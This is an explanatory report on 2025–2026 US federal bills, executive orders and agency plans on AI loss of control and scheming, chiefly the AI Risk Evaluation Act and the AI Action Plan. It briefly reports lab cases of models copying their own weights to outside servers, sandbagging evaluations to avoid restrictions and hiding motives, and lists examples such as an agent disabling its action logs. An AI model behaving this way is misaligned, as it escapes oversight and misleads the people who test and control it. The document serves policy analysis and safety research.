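# US federal bills and executive policy on AI loss of control and scheming, 2025–2026

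## Loss of control, scheming and how federal AI policy is made

US federal policy on AI loss of control consists of bills, executive orders, agency plans and voluntary agreements about AI systems that act outside human direction. Nearly all of it dates from 2025 and 2026. Before then, federal officials worried mostly about people using AI to make weapons or break into computers, and only a few clauses in one presidential order addressed systems that might evade their operators.

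### Loss of control, scheming and misuse

Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) access to its cloud accounts. If the agent copied itself to servers the company does not run and kept working there after staff switched off the original, that would be a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In policy debates, the phrase usually applies more broadly, to any system that the people responsible cannot readily correct or stop.

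Part of the example has already happened in a laboratory. Given the opportunity, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of loss of control in AI research or in other safety-critical industries, and the drafters of federal bills have written their own.

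OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda", where "aligned" means behaving as the developers intend. Çıtak (2025) reports in *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* that the researchers compared this to a stockbroker who breaks the law to maximize profits. For example, when researchers told models in experiments that high scores on a test of their abilities would lead to restrictions on their deployment, some models scored lower than usual. Calling this scheming does not assume that a model is conscious, because the term is based on the system's outputs and their effects.

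Loss of control and scheming can occur separately. A person might deliberately release a highly autonomous agent that nobody can later recall, without any deceit by the system. A scheming model may also fail immediately. In the laboratory cases that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, models that behaved this way typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Testing is the link between the two that matters for policy, because a government that relies on tests to find dangerous models may miss one that can perform differently under test.

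Misuse is a different risk because a person intends the harm, as when someone asks a model for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The two risks can overlap, since someone could instruct an AI system to escape its operators, and hacking skill helps both criminals and escaping agents. For misuse, testers mainly need to measure how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it. To assess loss of control, they also need to know what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, and what access and permissions it will have once in use.

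Experts disagree widely about how serious these risks are. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control in the severe sense they use, though the relevant abilities were improving. They say this leaves legislators with an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Much of the argument in Congress has been about whether it is worse to act too early or to wait too long.

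### Four lines of research

Evaluation, interpretability, AI control and robustness recur throughout federal documents, and each has a fairly specific job.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It helps developers or officials judge whether the model needs further safeguards before people rely on it. However, a model could behave worse than it did in any test, and models can also recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluator Apollo Research, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo could not treat its results as reliable evidence of alignment.

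Interpretability may offer a way around that difficulty. Researchers examine a model's internals to learn why it produces a given output, hoping to find signs of deception that its answers would not reveal. Some developers already include interpretability methods in their evaluations, but it remains unclear whether these methods work better than simpler techniques.

AI control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and try to keep its actions within limits anyway. For example, they might have people and a weaker, more trusted model monitor a stronger one and block actions that look dangerous.

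Robustness means behaving as intended under strange inputs or deliberate attack. AI products are still far from robust. In one 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 of them. Most work on robustness aims to prevent misuse, but an attacker who hijacks an agent also takes it out of its operator's control.

### What each instrument can compel

A statute has the most force. Both chambers of Congress must pass it, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. Courts then enforce it until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Only a statute can create new duties for companies and set punishments for violating them. For example, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that Senator Mitt Romney introduced that December, proposed fines of up to $1 million a day, as well as up to ten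 years in prison for anyone who knowingly deployed a model that the government had prohibited.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can reach private companies only through powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply, to require developers to report on their most powerful models. Tech groups threatened to challenge the order, according to the NOTUS article *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI Models*. An order also provides no money. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ends in the Federal Register with the usual clauses, which require agencies to act within existing law and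 available funds and give nobody a right to sue the government under the order. The next president can cancel such an order without Congress.

An agency plan is weaker still. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists recommended actions for departments, and the law firm Steptoe read its safety-related parts as mostly guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations. A plan can lead to binding regulations only where a statute lets the agency write them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has no power to write binding regulations.

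The last option is a voluntary accord, in which companies promise the government to do certain things. It can take effect within days and cover matters on which Congress has never legislated. However, it depends on the companies' continued willingness, and it does not bind developers that never sign.

### Where a bill can die

Every bill goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold hearings or a vote. Most bills get neither. The more subjects a bill covers, the more chairs have a say. For example, when Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), the House sent it to seven committees.

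A bill can clear committee and still fail. According to LegiScan, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* in July 2024. The bill would have given the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, a basis in statute. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, now lists it as defunct.

On the Senate floor, senators can block most bills with a filibuster, which prolongs debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 elections, so a bill that every Republican supported still needed seven other senators. Budget bills passed under a special procedure called reconciliation are exempt from the 60-vote threshold, but Senate rules limit them to taxing and spending.

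The Senate can pass a bill quickly, without a recorded vote, if a senator asks for unanimous consent and no colleague objects. If even one senator objects, the sponsors may still look for 60 votes, but that can take days of floor time, which the majority leader has little reason to give to a bill that is not a priority. Sponsors therefore often try to attach their text to a bill Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. The House and Senate must also agree on identical wording, and any bill still pending when a two-year Congress ends has to start over.

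A law can still fail for lack of money. Congress separates authorization, which creates or permits a programme, from appropriation, which funds it. Romney's bill authorized $50 million for a new AI office, but even if it had become law, the office would have had no new money until Congress provided some in a separate spending act.

### The starting point in early 2025

Biden's order briefly addressed loss of control. The text on GovInfo defines the powerful models it covers by three examples of serious danger: help with weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is close to what researchers call scheming. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to give the government their safety test results. Until official testing guidance existed, these had to include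 the results of any tests for "self-replication or propagation". This reporting requirement gave no official the power to stop a release.

Romney's bill would have created that power. He introduced it on 19 December 2024 with fellow Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test for developers to run before deploying a model. The office would then have had 90 days to review the model and could have prohibited its deployment.

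The bill did not cover loss of control, and its wording leaves little doubt that the omission was deliberate. Section 5 barred the office from requiring tests for any risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber ones. The bill's definition of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, closely followed the one in Biden's order, including the phrase "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but covered only the same five risks.

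The U.S. Senate text makes it difficult to treat an escaping AI system as a "cyber" risk, because the office was to compare a model's dangers with what a person could do without access to such a model, which is a measure of misuse. The bill also counted a model as deployed only when its developer gave access to it outside the developer's own custody, so a system that went wrong while in use inside the company would not have triggered a review. The only part of the bill that could have covered these cases was a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", due within three years and every two years after that, which would have resulted in a report to Congress.

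Senator Maggie Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, announced a bill dealing "exclusively" with those five threats. An earlier framework, which Senator Jack Reed's office published as *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, was just as narrow. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie, the spokesperson for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill more broadly as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment", but the bill's text addresses only misuse. The bill may have left out misalignment because the agencies and the Senate hearing that the sponsors cited in its findings had warned about weapons and national security threats.

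The *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) never came to a vote. FYI's entry on the bill records no action beyond its introduction, and the bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Romney, who had not sought re-election, left the Senate the same day.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended the only federal measure that named evasion of human control. Three days later, Trump told agencies to identify any actions they had taken under Biden's order that might obstruct American AI dominance, and to suspend, revise or rescind them where the law allowed. His advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. The administration argued that such rules held back an industry the country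 needed to lead. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described the Biden policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

The administration's vocabulary also changed. Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead. The administration later removed "safety" from the name of the government's testing institute, which became CAISI. Critics thought the change went beyond branding, and MacKenzie later told NOTUS that the White House had "actually rejected" AI safety as a concern. Steptoe saw a more mixed picture in the Action Plan that Trump's advisers produced in July 2025. The plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", but it has passages on interpretability, AI control and evaluating models for national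 security risks.

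## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, almost nine months after Romney's bill lapsed. Their bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a new Energy Department testing programme before release. Loss of control, which Romney's bill excluded, is first on the list of dangers the programme would test for.

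The sponsors promoted the bill mostly on grounds other than loss of control. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a press release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, Hawley said that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI", and Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market. Neither statement mentions loss of control, but a memo quoted in Axios's *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* does.

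Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2023 framework for AI legislation called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to a summary by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. S. 2938 would not create a licensing regime, but would have the Energy Secretary recommend one to Congress later.

### Which systems and which incidents

The bill applies to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of what they can do. Biden's order used the same figure. Biometric Update, a trade publication, pointed out in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that better algorithms can produce more capable models without a matching rise in computing, so some dangerous systems might fall below the threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take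 effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is scarcely easier than amending the statute.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill does not exempt small firms, so a start-up that substantially modified a very large open model would have the same duties as the company that trained it.

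The programme's main job is to collect data on how likely a given system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". This can be a loss-of-control scenario, scheming behaviour, a risk of weaponization by a hostile state, terrorist group or other adversary of the US government, a threat to critical infrastructure, or a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets. An attempt at any of these also counts. The list nearly reverses the emphasis of Romney's bill. A model that secretly disabled its own off switch would count as both loss of control and scheming, but an ordinary criminal's use of a model to make a poison might not count at all.

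The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough to meet it. The bill gives no examples, so the ones in the right-hand column were added for illustration.

| The AI system... | For example |
|---|---|
| acts contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot with instructions to answer in French answers in English |
| deviates from rules its designers or operators set | A coding agent edits files that its operator had put off limits |
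| alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization | An agent raises its own spending limit |
| goes beyond its intended scope | A scheduling assistant starts negotiating contracts |
| pursues goals other than the intended ones | A trading system inflates its reported returns instead of earning money |
| subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent turns off the software that logs its actions |
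| otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | A catch-all for harmful behaviour that the other six miss |

Only the last of these mentions harm, so the definition is far broader than the one Bengio and colleagues use. Nearly every model on the market has already had a loss-of-control scenario as the bill defines it, because they all sometimes ignore instructions. The bill attaches no penalty to an incident, but the broad definition could make the programme's data hard to use. If the department reported only how likely each model was to meet the definition, every figure would be close to 100%. Testers would have to grade incidents by severity, and the bill provides no scale for that.

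The bill defines scheming more narrowly, as behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", including hiding true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. Models that deliberately score low to avoid restrictions, as some did in OpenAI's experiments, would meet this definition. A model that openly refused to shut down probably would not, because it deceived nobody, though its refusal would still count as a loss of control. Testers would have to determine whether a wrong answer came from deceit or error.

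### Duties, fines and deadlines

The Energy Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Covered developers would have to participate and, on request, give the department the materials it needs to run the program. These may include nearly everything a rival would need to reproduce an AI system: its code, training data and weights, the software that implements it, and details of its architecture and training.

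Hawley's office described this as a requirement to submit product information before deployment. But under the Senate text, a developer doesn't have to submit materials until the Secretary asks for them, so an uninterested Secretary could leave the programme with very little to examine.

The bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system unless they are complying with both duties. Deploying means selling, releasing or otherwise providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing an open-source model. Violators would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum, whereas Romney's bill capped the fine at $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal left out Romney's prison terms, and their text does not specify who would impose the fine or how to set an amount above the minimum.

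Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. On 1 March the Secretary requests the weights, and the company refuses and releases the model the same day. It complies on 31 March, after 30 days of violation. The fine is at least $1 million a day, or $30 million. A court might count the refusal and the release as separate violations because they breach different subsections, which would double the minimum to $60 million. If the company had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it would owe nothing because the model would be below the threshold.

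It is doubtful that the penalty would hurt the largest companies if courts stay near the minimum, though Biometric Update judged it high enough to do so. A year of violations at the minimum rate would cost $365 million. The AI industry raised $259 billion from venture capital firms in 2025, according to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. A company that expected a big advantage from releasing early might decide to pay the penalty.

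The department would offer standardized and classified testing to developers that take part. Its methods would have to be at least as strong as the jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that it expects in the real world. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks. The department would also recommend containment protocols and contingency plans, but the bill does not require developers to adopt them.

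Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the department used its full 90 days to open the programme, it would have at most 270 days of testing to draw on. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that oversight might need. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

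The bill provides no new money for any of this, as Coyle (2025) noted in *S 2938 Introduced*, a review on the blog Chemical Facility Security News.

### Superintelligence and nationalization

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet all three conditions also qualifies. The second condition is a low bar for superintelligence, because a system that only equalled people at most tasks could qualify if it met the other two. By contrast, in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, a supporter of a later proposal described superintelligence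 as AI that "drastically" exceeds human performance "along all dimensions".

If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the department would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Its plan for Congress would also have to assess whether the systems it tested might exceed human oversight or threaten humanity's existence, and include options for cases of imminent concern.

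The department could recommend that the government take over a laboratory, but S. 2938 would not give it the power to seize a company or halt a training run. Congress would have to pass another law first. Reason incorrectly reported in 2026 that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it judged adverse events probable enough. The magazine worried that people would stop trying to advance the technology if the government could take any company whose product was too good. Even though the bill would not grant that power, investors might still hesitate to fund a company while officials were drawing up options for nationalizing it.

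### Can a model fail?

Much of the early coverage described the bill as an approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that the bill would keep a model from consumers until it met "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* described testing "and approval before deployment".

The bill contains no criteria for blocking a model's deployment based on its test results. It bars deployment only if the developer fails to participate in the evaluation program or provide the required materials. If testers found that a model lied about its abilities in half their trials and tried to disable its monitoring in a tenth, they would include this in their report to the developer. The developer could still release the model immediately if it had participated and provided the materials the Secretary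 requested.

On paper, S. 2938 is closer to a compulsory inspection than to a licence, but it never defines "participate". A Secretary might decide that a developer has not participated until the department finishes its tests, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. The office Romney proposed would have had 90 days. With a queue of models and no new money, the department could delay a release for months without rejecting the model.

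This is probably the most defensible version of an objection from Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Reason quoted as calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Coyle accepted that the text gives the department no regulatory oversight, but similarly thought that a duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, amounted to a "de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into an active one. The bill does not forbid such an expansion. Defining participation and setting a time limit on testing would address most of Ball's complaint, but not Coyle's prediction.

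Someone worried about loss of control might raise the opposite objection, that the programme protects nobody because no model can fail its tests. The purposes clause suggests the sponsors' likely response, since it presents the programme as a way to give Congress data before it regulates. That is a reasonable answer to the evidence dilemma if dangerous systems are several years away. If they arrive sooner, a company could release one and the department would have no authority to intervene.

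### Why the Energy Department?

The bill does not explain why it places the programme in the Energy Department rather than CAISI, but there is a practical case for the choice. The department oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has cleared staff and secure facilities for classified tests. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, cited the department's 17 national laboratories, 40,000 staff and classified computing. Biometric Update also mentioned the department's supercomputers, though it expected civil liberties groups and industry to question putting the programme in an energy agency. CAISI's lack of binding powers is a weaker reason, since Congress could give CAISI the same powers the bill would give the department.

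By April 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had put the same programme into Title VI of a discussion draft, according to a summary from her office. That month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) made the fullest case against housing the programme in the department. It called CAISI "a far more natural home" because CAISI already worked with both developers and the national laboratories, and argued that a second evaluator, built in 90 days without funding, would duplicate CAISI's work. The foundation also argued that creating CAISI had settled the debate over compulsory testing in favour of voluntary testing. This argument is less persuasive, because an administration's decision about its own agency does not bind Congress.

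The foundation's security argument is stronger. Model weights represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive, and every extra copy gives spies another target. The department had 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear components in American nuclear weapons. A thief could also run a stolen model outside its developer's control, so poor security at the department could help cause the kind of problem it was testing for.

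S. 2938 has no rules for how the department should store model weights and no provision for inspecting them on the developer's premises. Coyle added that the bill does not stop the department from sharing what it receives, including under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA already exempts trade secrets, which reduces this risk.

### Testing a model that hides its abilities

Government testers might find, as Apollo Research did with Claude, that a model's awareness of being tested makes the results unreliable. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that people had caught models hiding their motives. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a different federal framework and found there were still no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control.

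Most of the tests that S. 2938 specifies are meant for purposes other than detecting models that underperform of their own accord. Jailbreaking, for example, shows whether a determined user can get harmful output from a model, but it may reveal little about this kind of underperformance. The bill also provides for "blind model evaluations", without specifying what information would be withheld from whom. One useful version would be to include some models with known hidden abilities, without telling the testers which ones, and count how many they caught. The department could then tell Congress how reliable its results are.

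Access to the weights would help more, because testers could use interpretability methods or train the model a little further on a task to see whether an ability it had not shown suddenly appeared. Neither method is reliable yet, and both need skilled staff and computing time.

If a model deceived its evaluators, the harm would come through the department's plan for Congress. If scheming models looked safe in the data, the department might recommend weaker rules than the danger required. The deception would not earn anyone a false certificate, because no model can fail the evaluation.

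Even good tests would miss problems that appear only in use. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, cited in Biometric Update, has argued that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and that lawmakers should pair it with reports of incidents after release. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident but does not require anyone to report one.

### MIRI, Reason and the replies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, reviewed the bill favorably. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from MIRI's governance team, found only "a handful of small issues". Its author was pleased that the government would learn about powerful systems before their release, and took the clause on nationalization as a sign that the sponsors were serious about superintelligence. The author also valued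 the precedent, because other governments might find the United States more credible in negotiations once Congress had imposed even small burdens on AI development.

MIRI's post mainly criticizes the bill's timing. A developer can train a model and use it internally without deploying it in the bill's sense, and MIRI regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone even before internal use begins. The post therefore recommends mandatory disclosure before training and again before internal use. The bill goes a little further than this criticism suggests, because its definition of a covered developer includes those taking steps to start a training run, and the Secretary can request materials from covered developers whether or not they have released anything. However, officials would first have to know that there was something to ask about, and the bill does not require developers to tell them.

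MIRI also wanted the permanent plan to cover how the United States could be sure that nobody abroad was building superintelligence, most likely through international agreements that each side could verify. Otherwise, American rules might not reduce the danger.

An October 2025 article in Reason argued that the bill would set the country back in the global AI race because companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping the American lead. It also said Hawley was exaggerating the threat to jobs. How much the bill would slow a company depends largely on what participation requires. Handing over files the department might request should take little time, since the developer already has them, but waiting months for classified tests could make it miss a product cycle.

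Supporters relied on the industry's own predictions. In MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that if Silicon Valley was right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needed to "get serious about federal oversight". The argument has some force against companies that make such predictions to investors while opposing rules in Washington. It is weaker against Reason, which could doubt the predictions, and it does not address foreign competition.

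### In the Commerce Committee

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. The chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted federal AI rules mainly to prevent what he saw as a chaotic patchwork of state laws. The White House was no more receptive. Its AI Action Plan had put innovation ahead of guardrails two months earlier, as FedScoop observed in *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

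Blackburn signed on as a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) says that she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, because she sits on the committee and chairs one of its subcommittees, but that industry opposition could still stop it. Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists none of the committee's other 27 members as cosponsors, and the latest action it shows is still the September 2025 referral.

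The committee did approve some AI bills. *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee, lists a chatbot bill, a bill on young people's privacy and a bill on AI toys among the measures approved at a 2026 session. All of these concerned children, a subject on which Republicans and Democrats agreed more easily. S. 2938 had still not advanced by the end of the summer, and in September its sponsors wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

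## The AI Action Plan's research priorities and what agencies did about them

The tests in S. 2938 would depend on methods that do not yet work reliably, especially for detecting a model that hides its abilities. The Trump administration had recommended research on some of these methods in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, two months before the bill was introduced. Agencies could start this research without a new law.

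Most of the plan's more than 100 recommendations concern deregulation, data centres, exports and the use of AI in government. A dozen, under three headings, deal with understanding, controlling and testing AI systems.

### What the plan recommends

Trump's advisers presented the opacity of AI systems as a military problem. According to AGORA's text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), engineers know broadly how large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text) work, but often cannot explain why one produced a particular output. This makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict, which makes them hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. If researchers solved the problem, the United States could make fuller use of AI in national security.

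Loss of control does not appear in this argument or anywhere else in the plan. The advisers worried that commanders could not rely on an opaque system, and a dependable system would resolve that worry even if nobody knew why it worked. It would not reassure someone worried about scheming, because a scheming model may also work dependably until it has a reason to stop. The same research could help with both problems, since a method that finds the cause of a strange output might also find a hidden aim. But an agency that mainly wants usable military tools may lose interest in the research once the tools are good enough.

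The research section makes three recommendations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, should launch a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy should prioritize the same subjects in the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research. Several agencies should also organize a hackathon for American academics to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws. The plan does not define use control. In nuclear weapons work, the phrase means preventing people from using a weapon without authority, a concern closer to misuse than to loss of control.

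Under the plan's heading on evaluations, CAISI and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would publish guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations. CAISI would also bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. NIST would lead other science agencies in improving measurement methods, working with a consortium of outside organizations. The Energy Department and NSF would pay for testbeds, which are secure real-world settings where researchers can try out AI systems. The plan comes closest to giving test results legal effect where it recommends that regulators, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

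The last of the three headings covers national security risks in frontier models, which CAISI would lead tests for in partnership with the developers. The advisers listed cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; and "novel security vulnerabilities". Romney's bill lists the same risks except for explosives and novel security vulnerabilities.

The plan mentions "backdoors and other malicious behavior" only in AI systems from foreign adversaries. That gives CAISI a clear reason to test for sabotage that a Chinese developer built into a model used by Americans. To test an American model for a harmful aim it acquired by accident in training, CAISI would have to treat the aim as a novel security vulnerability, which is a broad reading of the phrase.

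None of the dozen recommendations has a budget or a completion date.

### Praise, and doubts about follow-through

Several groups that want more federal work on AI risks liked the research section. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), placed it "at the heart" of the plan and described it as a call for "major investment", although the plan names no sum. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the AI security think tank IAPS, described the DARPA programme and the promised place in the strategic plan as "great to see", and hoped that agencies would also take up subjects that companies neglect, such as what happens when many AI agents interact. An article in Breaking Defense, a defence news site, described language models as unpredictable and therefore hard to trust, even when lives were not at stake.

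The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, thought the research agenda was ambitious, but its own earlier proposals had gone further. It had urged the government to favour interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes uses, and to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Purchasing rules would put pressure on companies immediately, whereas research helps only if it succeeds and somebody adopts the results. Trump's advisers wanted to use federal purchasing to influence models for a different purpose, recommending that agencies contract only with developers whose language models were free of "top-down ideological bias".

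*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an article from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also raised doubts. It welcomed the plan's boost to innovation but listed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that might need more federal involvement. This is surprising because the plan has a section on interpretability, but the article may mean that the section's three recommendations will achieve little without funding.

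### Where each item stood

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, audited the whole plan up to 27 August 2026 in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It found that agencies had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and started nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources. It counted a recommendation as complete if an agency had produced the relevant public output, which might be only a document, and it found the record strongest where issuing a document was enough. It suggested that Congress require a regular public report on all 103.

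The table shows the status of the research items and two of the testing items as of early December 2026. CAISI and NIST are responsible for most of the other testing items.

| Recommendation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Partly done | DARPA launched AI Forge in June 2026 and its first call for proposals has closed, but no award appears to be public |
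| Priority in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan | No public trace | The White House science office does not appear to have published a new plan |
| Hackathon for academics | Unclear | AI Forge's published procedure has researchers pitch proposals, with no hackathon |
| Testbeds | Partly done | The Wilson Center lists NSF-funded testbeds in several industries |
| National security tests of frontier models | Partly done | The Wilson Center names three CAISI evaluations, all of Chinese models |

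For American models, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review before release.

### How AI Forge works

DARPA prepared its programme at a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen Pentagon and intelligence agencies. It published the launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), on 1 June, a little over ten months after the Action Plan. The research agenda released with it, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the plan's recommendation in a footnote, which shows that the programme is meant to carry it out. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a June post on LessWrong, shared the announcement on a forum where many people worried about loss of control write.

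DARPA asked universities to describe, by 22 June, what they could contribute. It reported nearly 130 responses on its programme page and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". The responses show that universities would like the money and access to frontier models, but responding did not commit them to anything.

Two contractors, GovSignals and Riverside Research, run the programme's forum from day to day. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the website, describes the selection process. Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to universities in the forum, and each university may submit one five-page abstract on one research problem. A governing council picks some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Each winner gets a 12-month award and demonstrates its results to the council at the end. New calls should come about every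 six months.

Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and foreign participants need approval before the pitch stage. Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle. Companies can join as partners if Riverside agrees, but national laboratories cannot take part. This excludes the Energy Department's laboratories, which are a main reason to house S. 2938's programme in that department. Researchers should release their results under permissive open-source licences, so if a project produced a better way to contain an agent, any developer could use it.

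The projects are fairly small. In its request for information, DARPA told universities to expect $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. The organizers capped first-cycle projects at $1.5 million each, including labour and overhead. Projects receive computing separately, as credits for cloud services and commercial models, with no fixed limit per project. DARPA does not appear to have published a total budget.

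In late August the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first cycle as closed. On 24 October DARPA's own page still described the forum in the future tense. A month later the organizers had posted new research problems for the second cycle, next to an outdated notice that the schedule would appear on 23 October. More than sixteen months after the Action Plan, there was still no public sign that a university had received an award.

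### What the researchers would study

DARPA's research agenda is the best guide to what the money would pay for, because there are no funded projects to examine. It lists 15 problems, five each in interpretability, control and robustness.

The interpretability problems begin with distinguishing correlation from cause. If a model labels a truck as hostile and an explanation method highlights the truck's antenna, the operator still does not know whether the antenna led to the label. Researchers could find out by altering the part of the model that represents antennas and seeing whether the label changes. DARPA wants such tests to work on large models and to help predict how the same mechanism will behave under stress.

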